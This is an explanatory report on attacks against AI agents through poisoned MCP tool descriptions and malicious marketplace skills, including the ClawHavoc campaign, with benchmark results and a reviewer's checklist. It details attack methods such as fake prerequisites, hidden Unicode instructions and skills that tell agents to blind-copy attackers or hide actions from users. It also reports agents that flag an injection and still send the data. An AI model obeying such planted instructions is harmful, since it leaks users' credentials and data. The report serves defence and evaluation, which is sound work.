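| Llama 4 Maverick | 44.1% |
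| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

The best models have clearly improved. Only 8 of 530 attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8, which explicitly refused 223 times, citing the poisoned description. In MCPTox, every model had refused less than 3% of the time. Instructions in invisible characters, like those Karliner hid in a rules file in 2025, also seem to have stopped working. They failed in all 209 valid runs.

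An agent can recognise an attack and still carry it out. Claude Sonnet 5 fell for only ten attacks, but in four of them it described the text as a prompt injection and then sent the data anyway. A warning in the agent's reply therefore doesn't prove that the attack failed.

The study counted several different outcomes as successes. The researchers confirmed that the secret reached their server in 255 runs, or about 3% of those with a valid result. That figure underestimates the danger, because in another 1,067 runs the agent put the attacker's address into a call to one of the malicious server's own tools. The tool recorded the call without passing anything on, but a real attacker would have written one that sent the data onward.

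The low figure for DeepSeek-R1 is also hard to interpret. In MCPTox, 70.9% of attacks succeeded against a model of the same name. Shaikh and Montaruli did not measure how well each model performed without an attack, so their results don't show whether DeepSeek-R1 resisted the attacks or was poor at using these tools.

### What clients and frameworks add

None of the frameworks deliberately checked tool descriptions. Nine of the 12 set-ups had attack success rates between 23% and 26%, and the other three differed mostly because of unintended effects of their design. Pydantic AI's rate was 16.6% because it rejects a tool whose name is already taken, which blocked 14 of the scenarios before they reached the model. AG2's rate was 4.6% because it rarely completed the outgoing calls, although the model still tried to make them. The highest rate was 34.4%, for smolagents, which presents tools to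 the model as pieces of code.

Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four organisations, which rejected all of them. LangChain replied that its library is meant to pass on a server's information unchanged. The maintainers of the MCP developer kit said the host application should review tool calls, and Microsoft said its AutoGen framework treats MCP servers as trusted. Each position is defensible, but together they leave whoever installs the tool with a description that nobody has checked.

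Finished applications vary more than frameworks do. In November 2025, Huang, Huang and colleagues tried four attacks on seven clients (*Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, 2026). The first attack was nearly identical to Invariant Labs' adding tool. Cursor failed all four tests and again handed over both files, seven months after the original warning. Claude Desktop blocked three attacks and partly blocked the fourth. Cline blocked three but ran a script from the internet when explicitly told to.

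Five of the seven clients did not check descriptions when a tool was added. Claude Desktop and Cline showed every input in their approval dialogs, but users had to scroll sideways to read long ones, so stolen text could be hidden from view.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model. Their evidence is weak, because four of the clients ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 while Cursor used its default mix of models, and the researchers attribute several of the successful defences to the model's refusals. The versions tested are also a year old. The tests do show that caution may not protect a user if the client hides what it is about to send.

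### Descriptions that win selection

An attacker who offers a tool for a common job only needs a description that gets the model to pick that tool over a rival, not one that contains a hidden instruction. The agent then sends the user's data to the attacker's program and receives only the message the program returns, so it has no way to check what else the program did.

Early poisoned tool descriptions contained crude boasts that a reviewer can spot. *MPMA* (2025) describes some that presented a tool as the best in the world and others that used advertising language. In tests reported in *MCPXKIT* (2025), descriptions that presented a tool as the best option succeeded more than 70% of the time.

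Dai and colleagues automated the search for subtler malicious descriptions. Their program starts with a genuine tool's description and has a language model rewrite it for the malicious tool. A test agent then chooses between the genuine tool, the malicious one and several others. The program uses examples of successful and unsuccessful wordings to guide the next round, while also favouring text that reads naturally. With the resulting descriptions, agents chose the malicious tool 83% of the time on average. GPT-5, which the program had not used in its search, chose it 92% of the time. None of the detectors the researchers tried flagged more than 4.25% of the descriptions. Human participants found them the least suspicious of the malicious descriptions they saw.

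In *When Tool Names Are Not Identities*, Anbiaee, Dadkhah and Ghorbani (2026) examined what makes an imitation tool work. They gave five models a genuine tool for fetching a dataset and an attacker's tool, and varied the name, description and input schema of the attacker's tool. They ran 50 trials of each combination, and half the requests stressed the trusted destination or the intended provider.

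Copying only a legitimate tool's name almost never worked. When the attacker's tool had the same name, description and inputs as the legitimate one, GPT-5.4, Qwen3.7 Max and DeepSeek V3 chose it every time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it in 84% of trials. Claude Sonnet 5 chose it in 6% and asked the user what to do in the other 94%, which is the sensible response to two tools that look the same. No model chose the attacker's tool when it had the same name and description but different inputs.

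The attack sometimes worked without a copied name. When an attacker's tool had an unrelated name but its description claimed some official approval and its inputs matched, DeepSeek V3 chose it in half the trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 42%, and Claude Sonnet 5 in none.

These results matter for how a client labels its tools. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026) describes a host that joins the server's name to each tool's name before passing it to the model. This prevents exact duplicates, but the server's name doesn't reliably identify a tool's source unless somebody has verified who runs the server. If the analyst has two tools that can query sales data, the simplest protection is to disconnect one.

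### Are more capable models easier to steer?

Wang and colleagues concluded that more capable models were often more susceptible, because tool poisoning exploits their skill at following instructions. Their best evidence is that all four Qwen3 models became easier to attack when they reasoned before answering. The attack success rate for Qwen3-8b rose from 14.0% to 41.8%. The evidence on model size is mixed. With reasoning on, the 14-billion-parameter model was safer than the 8-billion-parameter one, and the largest was safer than the second largest.

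It is plausible that stronger models are more vulnerable to poisoned tool descriptions when they have little training against such attacks. A weak model may miss an instruction buried among dozens of tool descriptions, or fail to plan the extra step it requires. A stronger model can detect the instruction and carry it out, so a model that is safe only because it misses such instructions will lose that safety as it improves.

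Training can change this. In the July 2026 tests, Anthropic's newer models were more capable and far safer than its earlier ones, with attack success rates below 2%, compared with 14.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But attacks succeeded twice as often against Mistral Large 3 as against the older Mistral Large 2, and more often than against the much smaller Ministral 3 14B. Shaikh and Montaruli think the developers' investment in safety training explains these differences. They inferred this from the results without examining any developer's training, but neither model size nor age explains the pattern.

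Research on related attacks mostly supports this. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a public competition in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts to steer agents through material the agents read. Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%, and a model's family and training mattered more than its capability. In *INFUSE* (2026), another test of indirect injection, 26.3% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5, 12.6% against the newer GPT-5.4 and only 8.4% against the small GPT-5-Nano.

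Reasoning no longer seems to be a consistent weakness either. *CAVEAT* (2026) tested shopping agents in settings designed to steer them away from the best purchase. GPT-5.6-Sol made the best purchase 51.7% of the time with little reasoning and 90.0% with a lot. This shows that more reasoning can help a model withstand pressure, but it does not refute the MCPTox result, because resisting a sales pitch is a different task from resisting a poisoned description.

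Some attacks work almost as well on newer models as on older ones. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) compares how older and newer models handle tools that websites offer to agents. Attacks that relied on a description's wording were at most 18 percentage points less effective on the newer models. Those that needed only the malicious tool's presence still worked at least 94% of the time on average. An operator choosing a model should therefore look for its results on the attack in question, since a high score on general ability is little indication of how well the model resists that attack.

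### What laboratory success rates leave out

A low rate such as 1.5% mostly means that few of the tested attacks work on a model. The tests do not support reading it as a small chance of trouble each time an agent runs. When Shaikh and Montaruli repeated their whole experiment, 93.5% of the combinations gave the same result as before. An attack that works once will therefore probably work again, and an attacker needs to find only one.

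Attackers can also adapt their wording, whereas most benchmarks keep it fixed. In *MCP-ITP*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had one language model repeatedly rewrite poisoned descriptions while a second tested whether they worked and a third checked whether they looked malicious. On a set of MCPTox cases, the success rate against DeepSeek-V3 rose from 44.8% to 78.4%. The largest gain was on GPT-3.5-turbo, from 48.2% to 84.2%. That starting point is doubtful, because Wang and colleagues had measured less than 7% for the same model on the same type of case. Rewriting made almost no difference on DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. These are all older models, and the gains may not carry over to current ones. However, newer models may have seen published attacks during training, so their scores on familiar wording could make them look safer than they are.

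Grading can also go wrong. In *Labels Are Not Endpoints*, Ahmed and Abbas (2026) audited their own study of poisoned MCP tools and found that the grading program factored in whether a tool was supposed to be poisoned. An agent that did exactly what the user had authorised could count as a victim if the run was labelled "poisoned". After correcting this, they reclassified 58 supposed attacks as normal behaviour, leaving three verified leaks of protected data and one case of unauthorised forwarding. The 10,200 recorded runs also repeated only 180 different requests, so they provide less evidence than their number suggests.

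Laboratory agents also differ from the analyst's. Shaikh and Montaruli gave theirs a secret to steal and a tool that could send it anywhere, and each test consisted of a single request with a malicious server already connected. An agent that cannot reach the internet might be safer than the ones they tested. One that works unattended for hours with a company's email account could do much more damage. The tests don't measure how often people come across poisoned tools, because the researchers supplied one every time.

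An operator who needs a figure for a particular agent has to test that agent with its own tools and settings. Shaikh and Montaruli have published their testing program, mcpvenom, for anyone to use. The operator needs to repeat the test when the model changes, which can happen without notice. Eight of the 18 model names Shaikh and Montaruli used had no version date, so those names may later refer to different models.

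## Judging the danger of public skill and plugin marketplaces

Researchers have searched public marketplaces, mostly for malicious skills, to find out how likely the analyst is to encounter a malicious item. Their estimates range from about one skill in a thousand to almost half, largely because the studies count different things.

### The ClawHavoc campaign

ClawHub serves users of OpenClaw, an AI agent that people connect to their email, messages and calendars. In January 2026, anyone with a GitHub account more than a week old could publish there, according to VPN Central's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills*. Secure Blink's *Open Claw marketplace flooded with 341 malicious skills* dates the first malicious uploads to between 27 and 29 January. By 1 February there were more than 230 on ClawHub and GitHub.

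The security company Koi then audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and judged 341 of them malicious. It attributed 335 to a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. Koi's *ClawHavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting* (2026) explains how the attack worked:

1. A skill offered something useful, such as summarising YouTube videos or tracking a cryptocurrency wallet. Its documentation looked professional, but a "Prerequisites" section claimed that the skill needed a second program.
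2. On Windows, the instructions linked to a ZIP file and gave the password to open it. Automated antivirus scanners can't see inside a locked archive, so they missed the malware.
3. On a Mac, the instructions led to a text-sharing site with a command to paste into the terminal. The command was encoded, which hid the fact that it downloaded a program from the attackers' server.
4. Once the program ran, the Windows version could record keystrokes. The Mac version was Atomic Stealer, which criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It steals saved passwords, browser data, SSH keys and more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet.

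The skill needed to contain only a few sentences and a link. The attackers could also change the malware behind the link without editing the published skill.

Cryptocurrency tools were the most common disguise, used by 111 skills. Another 17 claimed to connect an agent to Google services such as Gmail and Sheets, and 29 had names similar to "ClawHub" to catch people who mistyped it.

The six malicious skills outside the ClawHavoc campaign used other methods. Two contained working code for searching a prediction market, with a backdoor hidden among hundreds of ordinary lines. The backdoor opened whenever someone ran a search. Someone who read the installation instructions carefully could have spotted a ClawHavoc skill, but not either of these two.

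### Why the published counts differ

Several counts of malicious skills on ClawHub date from the first three weeks of February. The lowest is from Snyk, which sells security software. Its researchers confirmed 76 cases by hand (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, 2026). The highest is from Antiy, another security company, as reported by VPN Central.

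| Count | Who counted | Date in 2026 | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76 | Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (Snyk) | 5 February | Skills confirmed by hand, in a study of 3,984 |
| 341 | Koi | 1–2 February | Malicious skills among the 2,857 on ClawHub |
| 824 | Koi | 16 February | Malicious skills found as ClawHub grew to over 10,700 |
| 1,184 | Antiy | 5 February | Malicious packages linked to 12 accounts |

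Koi's two figures differ because they are from different dates, and ClawHub almost quadrupled in size in two weeks while the attackers kept uploading. Snyk's figure is low because its researchers didn't have time to review every skill their scanner had flagged. Antiy started from the publishers, one of whom had uploaded 677 packages, and its total apparently includes packages that ClawHub had already taken down. Attackers also republish the same skill under new names, and Snyk counted each copy separately.

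Percentages are even less reliable. *SkillGate* (2026) describes 1,184 malicious packages as roughly 20% of the skills on ClawHub, while *SKILLLITE* (2026) gives the same percentage for just over 800. These imply totals of about 5,900 and 4,000 skills. Koi's own figures work out at 12% in early February and less than 8% two weeks later. All of these percentages describe a marketplace under attack, so they are a poor guide to what is there today.

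### 157 malicious skills out of 98,380

The most careful search covered two other registries, skills.rest and skillsmp.com, which list skills hosted on GitHub. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, collected every skill they could from both in January 2026 and narrowed them down in stages:

| Stage | Skills remaining |
|---|---|
| Collected from the two registries | 98,380 |
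| Matched a suspicious pattern in the code or instructions | 4,287 |
| Did something suspicious when run | 762 |
| Confirmed as malicious by two reviewers | 157 |

To select candidates, the researchers searched scripts for 14 patterns, such as collecting access keys or downloading and running code, and used a language model to look for manipulative instructions in SKILL.md. They then ran each of the 4,287 candidates in an isolated container with fake credentials and recorded its network traffic and file access. Finally, two researchers independently reviewed the 762 skills that had behaved suspiciously. They rejected 605, most of which were legitimate tools, such as those for security testing or managing passwords.

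The 157 confirmed cases are 0.16% of the total, or about one skill in 630. After Liu and colleagues reported them, the registries' maintainers removed or delisted them all, which suggests that few were wrongly flagged.

Most of the malicious skills were one of two types. Liu and colleagues call 110 of them "data thieves", which download and run a script from the internet and usually also collect passwords or access keys. They call another 16 "agent hijackers", which use written instructions to override the agent's normal rules. Only eight skills did both.

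One of the hijackers, an email skill, would have suited an attack on the analyst. It told the agent to blind-copy an attacker without asking or telling the user. Her colleagues would receive a normal sales report on Monday, and the attacker would receive a copy. Another skill, which connected an agent to Slack, banned the agent from using the tool that lets it ask the user questions.

Written instructions also mattered in the skills that steal data. Liu and colleagues found 632 harmful or risky elements in the 157 skills, of which 84.2% were in SKILL.md and only 8.5% were in executable code.

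A single actor published 85 of the 157 skills (54.1%), each impersonating a different brand. The actor used the same template for all of them, promising users that their credentials would never be transmitted and then having them install a script from the actor's server. Nearly all 85 were data thieves, so the two types would be much closer in number without this publisher.

The true number of malicious skills is probably higher than 157. The researchers never ran the 94,093 skills that matched none of their patterns. They stopped each run after 60 seconds, so they would have missed any attack that waited longer. They would also have missed any attack that detected the container. To estimate how many they had missed, they examined 413 of the unconfirmed candidates and found that 1.9% were attacks that needed several sessions to unfold. At that rate, there would be about 80 more malicious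 skills among all the unconfirmed candidates.

A further 93.2% of the sample contained dormant triggers, code or instructions that act only under conditions the test never produced. A dormant trigger can be harmless, and Liu and colleagues did not count these skills as malicious. But the test did not show what most of the suspicious skills would do on a real computer.

### Malicious skills and insecure ones

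Many alarming figures combine skills written to do harm with skills written carelessly. Besides its 76 confirmed cases, Snyk reported that its scanner found at least one critical issue in 534 skills (13.4%) and a less serious one in 1,467 (36.8%). *Under the Hood of SKILL.md* (Saha, Faghih and Feizi, 2026) cites an article by the same Snyk researchers whose title describes the latter group as "1467 malicious payloads". Snyk's technical report doesn't support that title, because it separates malicious skills from vulnerable ones.

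Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, uses its skill to tell agents to check its website regularly and replace their own instructions whenever a new version appears. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that whoever controls the website could take over the agents of all 1.5 million users by changing one page, though they do not accuse Moltbook of attacking anyone. An installer has good reason to reject such a skill, but it should not count as an attack.

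The marketplaces' own scanners give still higher figures. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports that in March 2026 these scanners flagged 46.8% of skills on ClawHub, 23.0% on Skills.sh and 6.0% on SkillsDirectory. Such wide differences reflect the scanners more than the skills. Holzbauer and colleagues compared the skill in each of 2,887 flagged cases with the GitHub project it came from. A skill that reads passwords, for example, looks suspicious by itself but makes sense inside a password manager's project. Only 15 cases (0.52%) still looked suspicious after this comparison.

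That result is strong evidence that most alerts are false alarms, but the comparison can also pass a malicious skill as safe. It tests whether a skill fits its project, and an attacker can build a convincing project around a malicious skill or take over an abandoned project. It also requires a GitHub project, whereas ClawHub hosts its skills itself.

By mid-2026, Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé had carried out a second large search for confirmed cases, scanning 134,934 skills from LobeHub, Skills.sh and ClawHub (*Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, 2026). Two of the researchers then reviewed 359 skills that their program had flagged. They agreed that 131 were malicious, 80 were tools for offensive security work and 27 were harmless, but could not agree on the other 121.

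That is a third of the cases, even though both reviewers had experience in computer security and read each skill in full. Counts of "confirmed" skills therefore depend on how strict the reviewers are, as well as how thorough.

Of the 131, 49 were obviously malicious from their names or instructions. The other 82 hid the attack behind a plausible purpose. One of these was presented as a way to prepare a software project for release, but it uploaded every file likely to contain a password or key. Its instructions described the destination as the team's shared storage and directed the agent to finish the job without asking for approval.

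Confirmed cases make up about one skill in a thousand across all three marketplaces. ClawHub alone had 48 among 30,228 skills, or one in 630, which matches the rate Liu and colleagues found on two other registries. These are minimum figures, because Etteib and colleagues set their program to raise few false alarms and concentrated on written instructions rather than malicious code.

### One attack repeated many times

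A marketplace can contain many malicious skills but few kinds of attack. For *MalSkillBench*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) collected 703 malicious skills that attackers had published on ClawHub, recovering deleted ones from the marketplace's version history. Of these, 607 (86.3%) relied on a fake prerequisite, as the ClawHavoc skills did. Two accounts had published 569 of the 703.

Guo and colleagues' collection method somewhat exaggerates this concentration, because they started from attacks that security companies and others had already reported, then looked for more skills by the same accounts. A lone attacker whom nobody had noticed was less likely to be included. But Liu and colleagues searched for suspicious behaviour rather than known names, and they also traced more than half their cases to one actor.

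Only 12 of the 703 skills, or 1.7%, attacked the agent itself rather than the computer it ran on. One added a hook to Claude Code's settings that made every later session fetch and run the attacker's code, even if the user never opened the skill again. Another rewrote the agent's stated purpose and instructed it to spread the new instructions to other agents.

Snyk's report seems to contradict this, because Snyk found prompt injection in 91% of its confirmed cases, but the disagreement is mostly about definitions. Snyk counts any deceptive instruction outside a skill's stated purpose as prompt injection. Guo and colleagues classify a fake prerequisite by its result, malware delivery, although elsewhere in their paper they also use one as an example of prompt injection.

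Because the attacks in this collection are so repetitive, users could have avoided most of them by refusing every skill that asks for an extra download from an unknown source. The repetition also makes scanners harder to judge, since one that recognises fake prerequisites can score well on known attacks and still miss others.

### How attackers get their skills chosen

High download counts and good reviews are weak evidence that a skill is safe. During ClawHavoc, automated accounts downloaded malicious skills in bulk and left positive reviews, according to security companies cited by Li, Wu and colleagues. One skill reached the top of its category before anyone discovered that it was malicious.

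An attacker can also raise a skill's search ranking by changing its text. Many registries convert the search query and each skill's text into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and rank the skills by how closely their embeddings match the query's. Saha and colleagues took 100 popular ClawHub skills and added about 20 tokens to each SKILL.md. A program chose the tokens, which could be near-nonsense, to bring the text's embedding closer to that of a search term such as "travel". With an OpenAI embedding model, 80% of the altered skills reached the top ten and 56% reached the top three.

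The first figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because each altered skill competed only with the 20 leading skills in its category, and about half would have reached the top ten by chance. The second figure is better evidence, since only about 15% would have reached the top three by chance.

ClawHub's ranking also considers downloads. In a simulation of that ranking, altered skills with an average number of downloads beat the baseline 74% of the time. Those with no downloads beat it 94% of the time at launch but only 40% an hour later. A new malicious skill may therefore be most visible before anyone has had time to report it.

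When several installed or available skills suit a task, the agent itself chooses which to use. Saha and colleagues gave an agent two skills that did the same thing, but added a sentence to the description of one. The sentence exaggerated the skill's abilities, told the agent to use it, or claimed that it was trustworthy or well maintained. Across four models, including GPT-5, the agent picked the skill with the extra sentence 77.6% of the time, whereas an agent with no preference would have picked it half the time. Tool descriptions can influence which tool an agent picks in much the same way.

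### Whether agents follow malicious skills

A malicious skill does little harm if the agent ignores it. *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested two coding agents on 2,826 malicious skill files. The researchers took 471 real attack commands from a library that security teams use for practice and had six language models each write a harmless-sounding description of every command. Each skill file presented its command as a "preflight" check that the agent had to run before starting work. They then asked the agent to build a simple web app.

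Gemini CLI, running Gemini 3 Flash, accepted the malicious step in about 96% of runs. Qwen Code, running Qwen3-Coder-Plus, accepted it in 72% to 74%, depending on how the researchers graded unclear cases. The agents explicitly recognised a threat in only 2% of all runs. When an attack failed, the agent had usually overlooked the step or moved on to the web app without running it.

These percentages count an agent as compromised if it said it would run the command. The researchers confirmed that a command had actually run in only one of 5,629 runs. They attribute this to their 120-second time limit and restrictive sandbox, which often stopped an agent after it had announced its plan. That explanation is reasonable, but the rate of completed attacks is still unknown.

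Qwen Code's runs were also hard to grade, because it often mentioned the step without clearly agreeing to it. One of the three language models that graded the runs marked 95% of the attacks as successful, and another only 22%. A human check of the disputed runs supported a figure of about 71%.

Yang and colleagues consider their rates a lower bound, since a more elaborate attack might succeed more often. But their set-up helped the attacker, because the agents could act without approval and the request itself included instructions to review the available skills and carry out the necessary steps. They also tested only two agents, and Shaikh and Montaruli found enormous differences between models when they tested poisoned tool descriptions. The result is good evidence that some agents will accept a dangerous command if it looks like routine preparation, but it should not be applied to every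 agent.

### What ClawHub's screening missed

OpenClaw first responded to ClawHavoc by adding a button for reporting suspicious skills. ClawHub then began scanning skills with VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus engines, and with ClawScan, which uses a language model to review a skill's instructions and code. ClawHub blocks downloads of skills that the scanners classify as malicious. On 1 June it announced that NVIDIA would help with screening.

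Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined the marketplace between February and May 2026, when VirusTotal and ClawScan were the main checks. It found five harmful skills that ClawHub had not blocked:

- Two skills for users of the trading platform TradingView repeated the ClawHavoc method, with a fake prerequisite and a text-sharing site. The malware and the server were new. ClawHub's audit had passed one of them and returned no verdict on the other.
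- One skill put its malicious command at the start of a README file and followed it with 22 megabytes of filler. Many scanners skip very large files. The security company JFrog had exposed this skill in March, but it was still available in mid-May.
- One skill gave financial advice and made the agent recommend products through the publisher's affiliate links. The publisher could change the recommendations at any time by editing a file on its own website.
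- One skill had agents pool their users' cryptocurrency to launch a token. The operator bought in first at the lowest price and could then sell to outside buyers who mistook the agents' purchases for real demand.

The last two used the agent to make money for their publishers but contained no conventional malware, so a count limited to stolen credentials or remote access would leave them out.

OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported the skills. Unit 42 did not say how many skills it had checked, so its five cases show that the screening has gaps but not how large they are.

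Some evidence suggests that conditions on ClawHub improved. Koi classed nearly 8% of its skills as malicious in mid-February, while Etteib and colleagues confirmed 0.16% as malicious later in the year. The two groups used very different methods, so part of the drop may not be real, but removals and screening probably explain much of it. A clean result from ClawHub is still weak evidence that a particular skill is safe. In the screening system that Saha and colleagues modelled on ClawHub's, skills judged "suspicious" also stay available, with a warning.

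### Downloads, victims and who does the counting

None of these studies counts victims. VPN Central reports that some ClawHavoc skills had thousands of downloads, but attackers inflate those numbers, and researchers and automated scanners download skills too. A person who downloads a skill may never use it. If the skill uses a fake prerequisite, the person or agent must also install that second program before anything is stolen. Some people do fall for these attacks. *SKILLLITE* cites a June 2026 notice from CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the European Union's institutions, about a fake "DeepSeek-Claw" skill that got developers and agents to run malicious installation steps.

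Much of the evidence comes from companies that sell security products. Koi's post introduced its own scanner for OpenClaw users, Snyk's report recommends Snyk's scanner, and Unit 42's article lists Palo Alto Networks' products, which now include Koi's. Antiy also sells security software. This doesn't make their findings wrong. OpenClaw acted on Unit 42's reports, and Snyk's count of confirmed cases was the lowest of those published in February. But the large searches by university researchers (Liu, Etteib, Holzbauer and their colleagues) are a better basis for estimating how common malicious skills are.

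All these figures describe skills. Liu and colleagues deliberately left out MCP servers, and none of the searches measured how often a plugin connects an agent to a malicious server. The analyst can use one in several hundred as a rough minimum rate for the skill in her weekly-report plugin, but she has no comparable figure for the server that will query her company's sales data and send its email.

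## Reviewing a skill or tool before installing it

Marketplace statistics don't help decide whether the analyst's own plugin is safe, so she or her IT department has to examine it. A sensible review starts with the quickest steps, so the reviewer can reject a bad item before spending much time on it.

| Step | What it can catch | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Save the exact text the model will read | Instructions that a client's approval window shortens or leaves out | Minutes, plus an isolated machine for an MCP server |
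| 2. Make invisible characters visible | Text that a person cannot see | Seconds |
| 3. Compare the stated purpose with the access | An item that reaches for more than its job requires | A few minutes of judgement |
| 4. Read the prose and the scripts together | Fake prerequisites, and scripts that break the promises in the prose | Most of the reviewer's time, and somebody who can read code |
| 5. List every outside address | Downloads from strangers, unclaimed names, pages that may change | Minutes |
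| 6. Run the item in a sandbox with decoy credentials | Theft or damage that nobody noticed while reading | Setting up the sandbox, then a minute or two per skill with an automated tool |

Anthropic's *Skills for enterprise*, a guide for companies that use its agents, has a similar checklist. It also tells reviewers to look for passwords written into the files, instructions to hide actions from the user, and ways data could leave through the agent's replies. The guide advises against authors reviewing their own skills.

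### Getting the text the model will read

For a skill, the reviewer needs everything in the downloaded folder, including the files that SKILL.md tells the agent to open. For an MCP server, the reviewer saves the tool list in the same way as for the inventory, before any application shortens or formats it.

A client's approval window may not show everything the model receives. Rashidi (2026), in *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol*, points out that a client prepares the window and the model's context separately, and that nothing in MCP requires the two to match. Rashidi tried eight ways of attacking an agent through what a server sends it. All eight got the attacker's material into what a client passes to the model, and a simple keyword filter missed four of them. Three of those four were visible but outside the tool's main description: in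 an input's description, in an input's default value, and in a name copied from a trusted tool. Rashidi didn't test whether any model obeyed, but the result is a good reason to read a tool's whole definition rather than rely on the approval window.

Attackers can also include text that the model reads but reviewers cannot see, as VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) describes. The reviewer should run the saved files through a program that lists every invisible character. Emoji and several writing systems use some of these characters legitimately, but a long run of them in an English tool description has no good explanation. Rashidi wants clients to check for them on the user's behalf and either show a placeholder for each one or refuse the tool.

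### Comparing the purpose with the access

Before reading the files, the reviewer writes down what the job should require, based only on the item's title and description. A weekly sales report requires read access to the sales data, a way to draw charts, and one email to known recipients. It does not require SSH keys, browser passwords or changes to the agent's settings, so if any of these appear in the files, they need an explanation.

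The author's declaration of which tools a skill uses is of little use to a reviewer. A skill can list tools in the header of SKILL.md, but the list only removes confirmation prompts for those tools and does not restrict the skill to them. *Beyond Maliciousness* examined 6,309 skills from ClawHub and skillsmp in July and August 2026. Of the 6,061 with a readable header, only 770 declared any tools, and 59% of those declared less than their files could do. Authors on ClawHub declared tools about twice as often as those on skillsmp, but 88% of their declarations understated the skill's access, compared with 31% on skillsmp. The header also has no field for access to credentials.

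The useful test of a skill is whether its stated purpose explains its access. Powerful access is not suspicious in itself. Half the skills in the same study showed evidence that they could run shell commands, 31% could send data over the network, and 13% could reach credentials. Rejecting every skill with any of these capabilities would rule out at least half of them.

### Reading the prose and the scripts together

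A reviewer has to compare a skill's instructions with its code, as two examples from Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) show. Both come from the tests in their paper, *SkillSentry*, which presents a tool that checks skills by running them. One skill, for health briefings, was supposed to delete temporary files only after the user confirmed, but its script deleted them without asking. The other was described as a read-only monitoring dashboard, but its setup script made a shared folder writable by every user of the machine. Skill Vetter, a scanner in which a language model reads the whole package, classified both skills as normal, in the first case because it relied on the skill's stated behavior.

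A careless author could have written either script. The reviewer doesn't need to determine whether the author was careless or malicious, because a skill that deletes files without the promised confirmation is unfit to install either way.

Some attacks are split between a skill's instructions and its code. By following the instructions, the agent prepares something that a script later uses. Neither part looks malicious on its own, so if different people review them, they have to compare their findings.

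Most skills are short enough to read in full. In the search by Etteib and colleagues, the average skill was about 1,900 tokens, or a few pages. But careful readers also raise false alarms. The reviewers in *Beyond Maliciousness* suspected one skill of recording a fingerprint of the user's device, until a second look at the file showed that the "fingerprint" was a random number. Reviewers in that study had to note the lines that supported each verdict, which made such mistakes easy to check.

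The same reviewers read every file of 140 skills that the study's automatic scan had rated harmless, and found no threat that the scan had missed. However, a sample this small could easily contain no malicious skills. The result rules out only a rate of missed threats above about 2.1%, which is 13 times the share of malicious skills in the census by Liu and colleagues.

### Listing the outside addresses

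The reviewer then lists every web address, package, code repository and account that the prose or scripts mention, and finds out who controls each one. *Beyond Maliciousness* used a program to check whether these names exist, whether the skill specifies an exact version of each package, and whether someone else could take over the host. An attacker can claim an unregistered name, and the existence of a name proves only that someone owns it. If an address redirects, the reviewer has to follow the redirects to the final address.

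Opening each address a skill links to would have exposed the fake prerequisites behind most of the known attacks on ClawHub. However, the reviewer sees only what each address returned on the day of the review. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) describes a harmless test skill that passed scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA before its makers swapped the linked content.

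### Running the item with decoy credentials

The last step is to let an agent use the item on a machine where it can't do any harm. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) describes a typical set-up, which is a disposable environment with a made-up home folder, project files, and passwords and keys that don't work. The reviewer gives the agent an ordinary task and records which programs it starts, which files it opens and what it connects to.

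Decoy credentials are also called honeytokens. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use one, so any attempt to log in with it is a strong sign of theft. The alarm can come days after the theft, when the thief first tries the credential. *PHANTOM* (2026) cautions that a skilled attacker can recognise a generic decoy, so decoys should follow the organisation's naming habits.

Opening a decoy file is weaker evidence of misbehavior than using its contents. A backup skill may have good reason to read the whole folder, and the agent might have opened the file without any skill installed. SkillSentry therefore runs each task four times, with and without the skill, both in an ordinary environment and in one that also contains a decoy. It doesn't attribute an action to the skill if the action also occurs without it. It reports a remaining action as a violation only if the action was completed and the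 skill's advertised job doesn't require it. Without the comparison runs, its false-alarm rate rose from about 3% to 10%.

Many harmful instructions take effect only under certain conditions. *Runtime Skill Audit* (2026) therefore prepares the files, accounts and saved state that each task would need, and replaces outside applications such as Gmail with imitations. The reviewer reads the skill before running it in a sandbox to learn what to prepare. When Li, Ying and colleagues ran skills without first studying the code, they caught 8% of the malicious ones in one collection and 4% in another. When they used the code as a guide, they caught about 95% in both.

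A test run that shows no harm is weak evidence that a skill or tool is safe. The agent may have refused the task, run out of time or never reached the harmful step, and both SkillSentry and *From Instructions to Exploits* separate such runs from clean results. The reviewer should also test with the model that the real agent uses. *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026) ran its sandbox tests with GPT-3.5-turbo, a model so old that it may fail to carry out instructions a current agent would follow. The same study called a skill malicious only if the sandbox recorded concrete harm. That standard is fair for publicly accusing a publisher, but someone deciding whether to install a skill can reject it on much weaker evidence.

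The IT department could test the weekly-report plugin by connecting the agent to a copy of the database with invented customers and to a mailbox of its own. The test would show whether the report went to anyone but the intended recipient, but not what the developer's remote server does with the sales figures it receives.

### Three kinds of scanner

Automatic scanners do parts of this work, and they come in three kinds.

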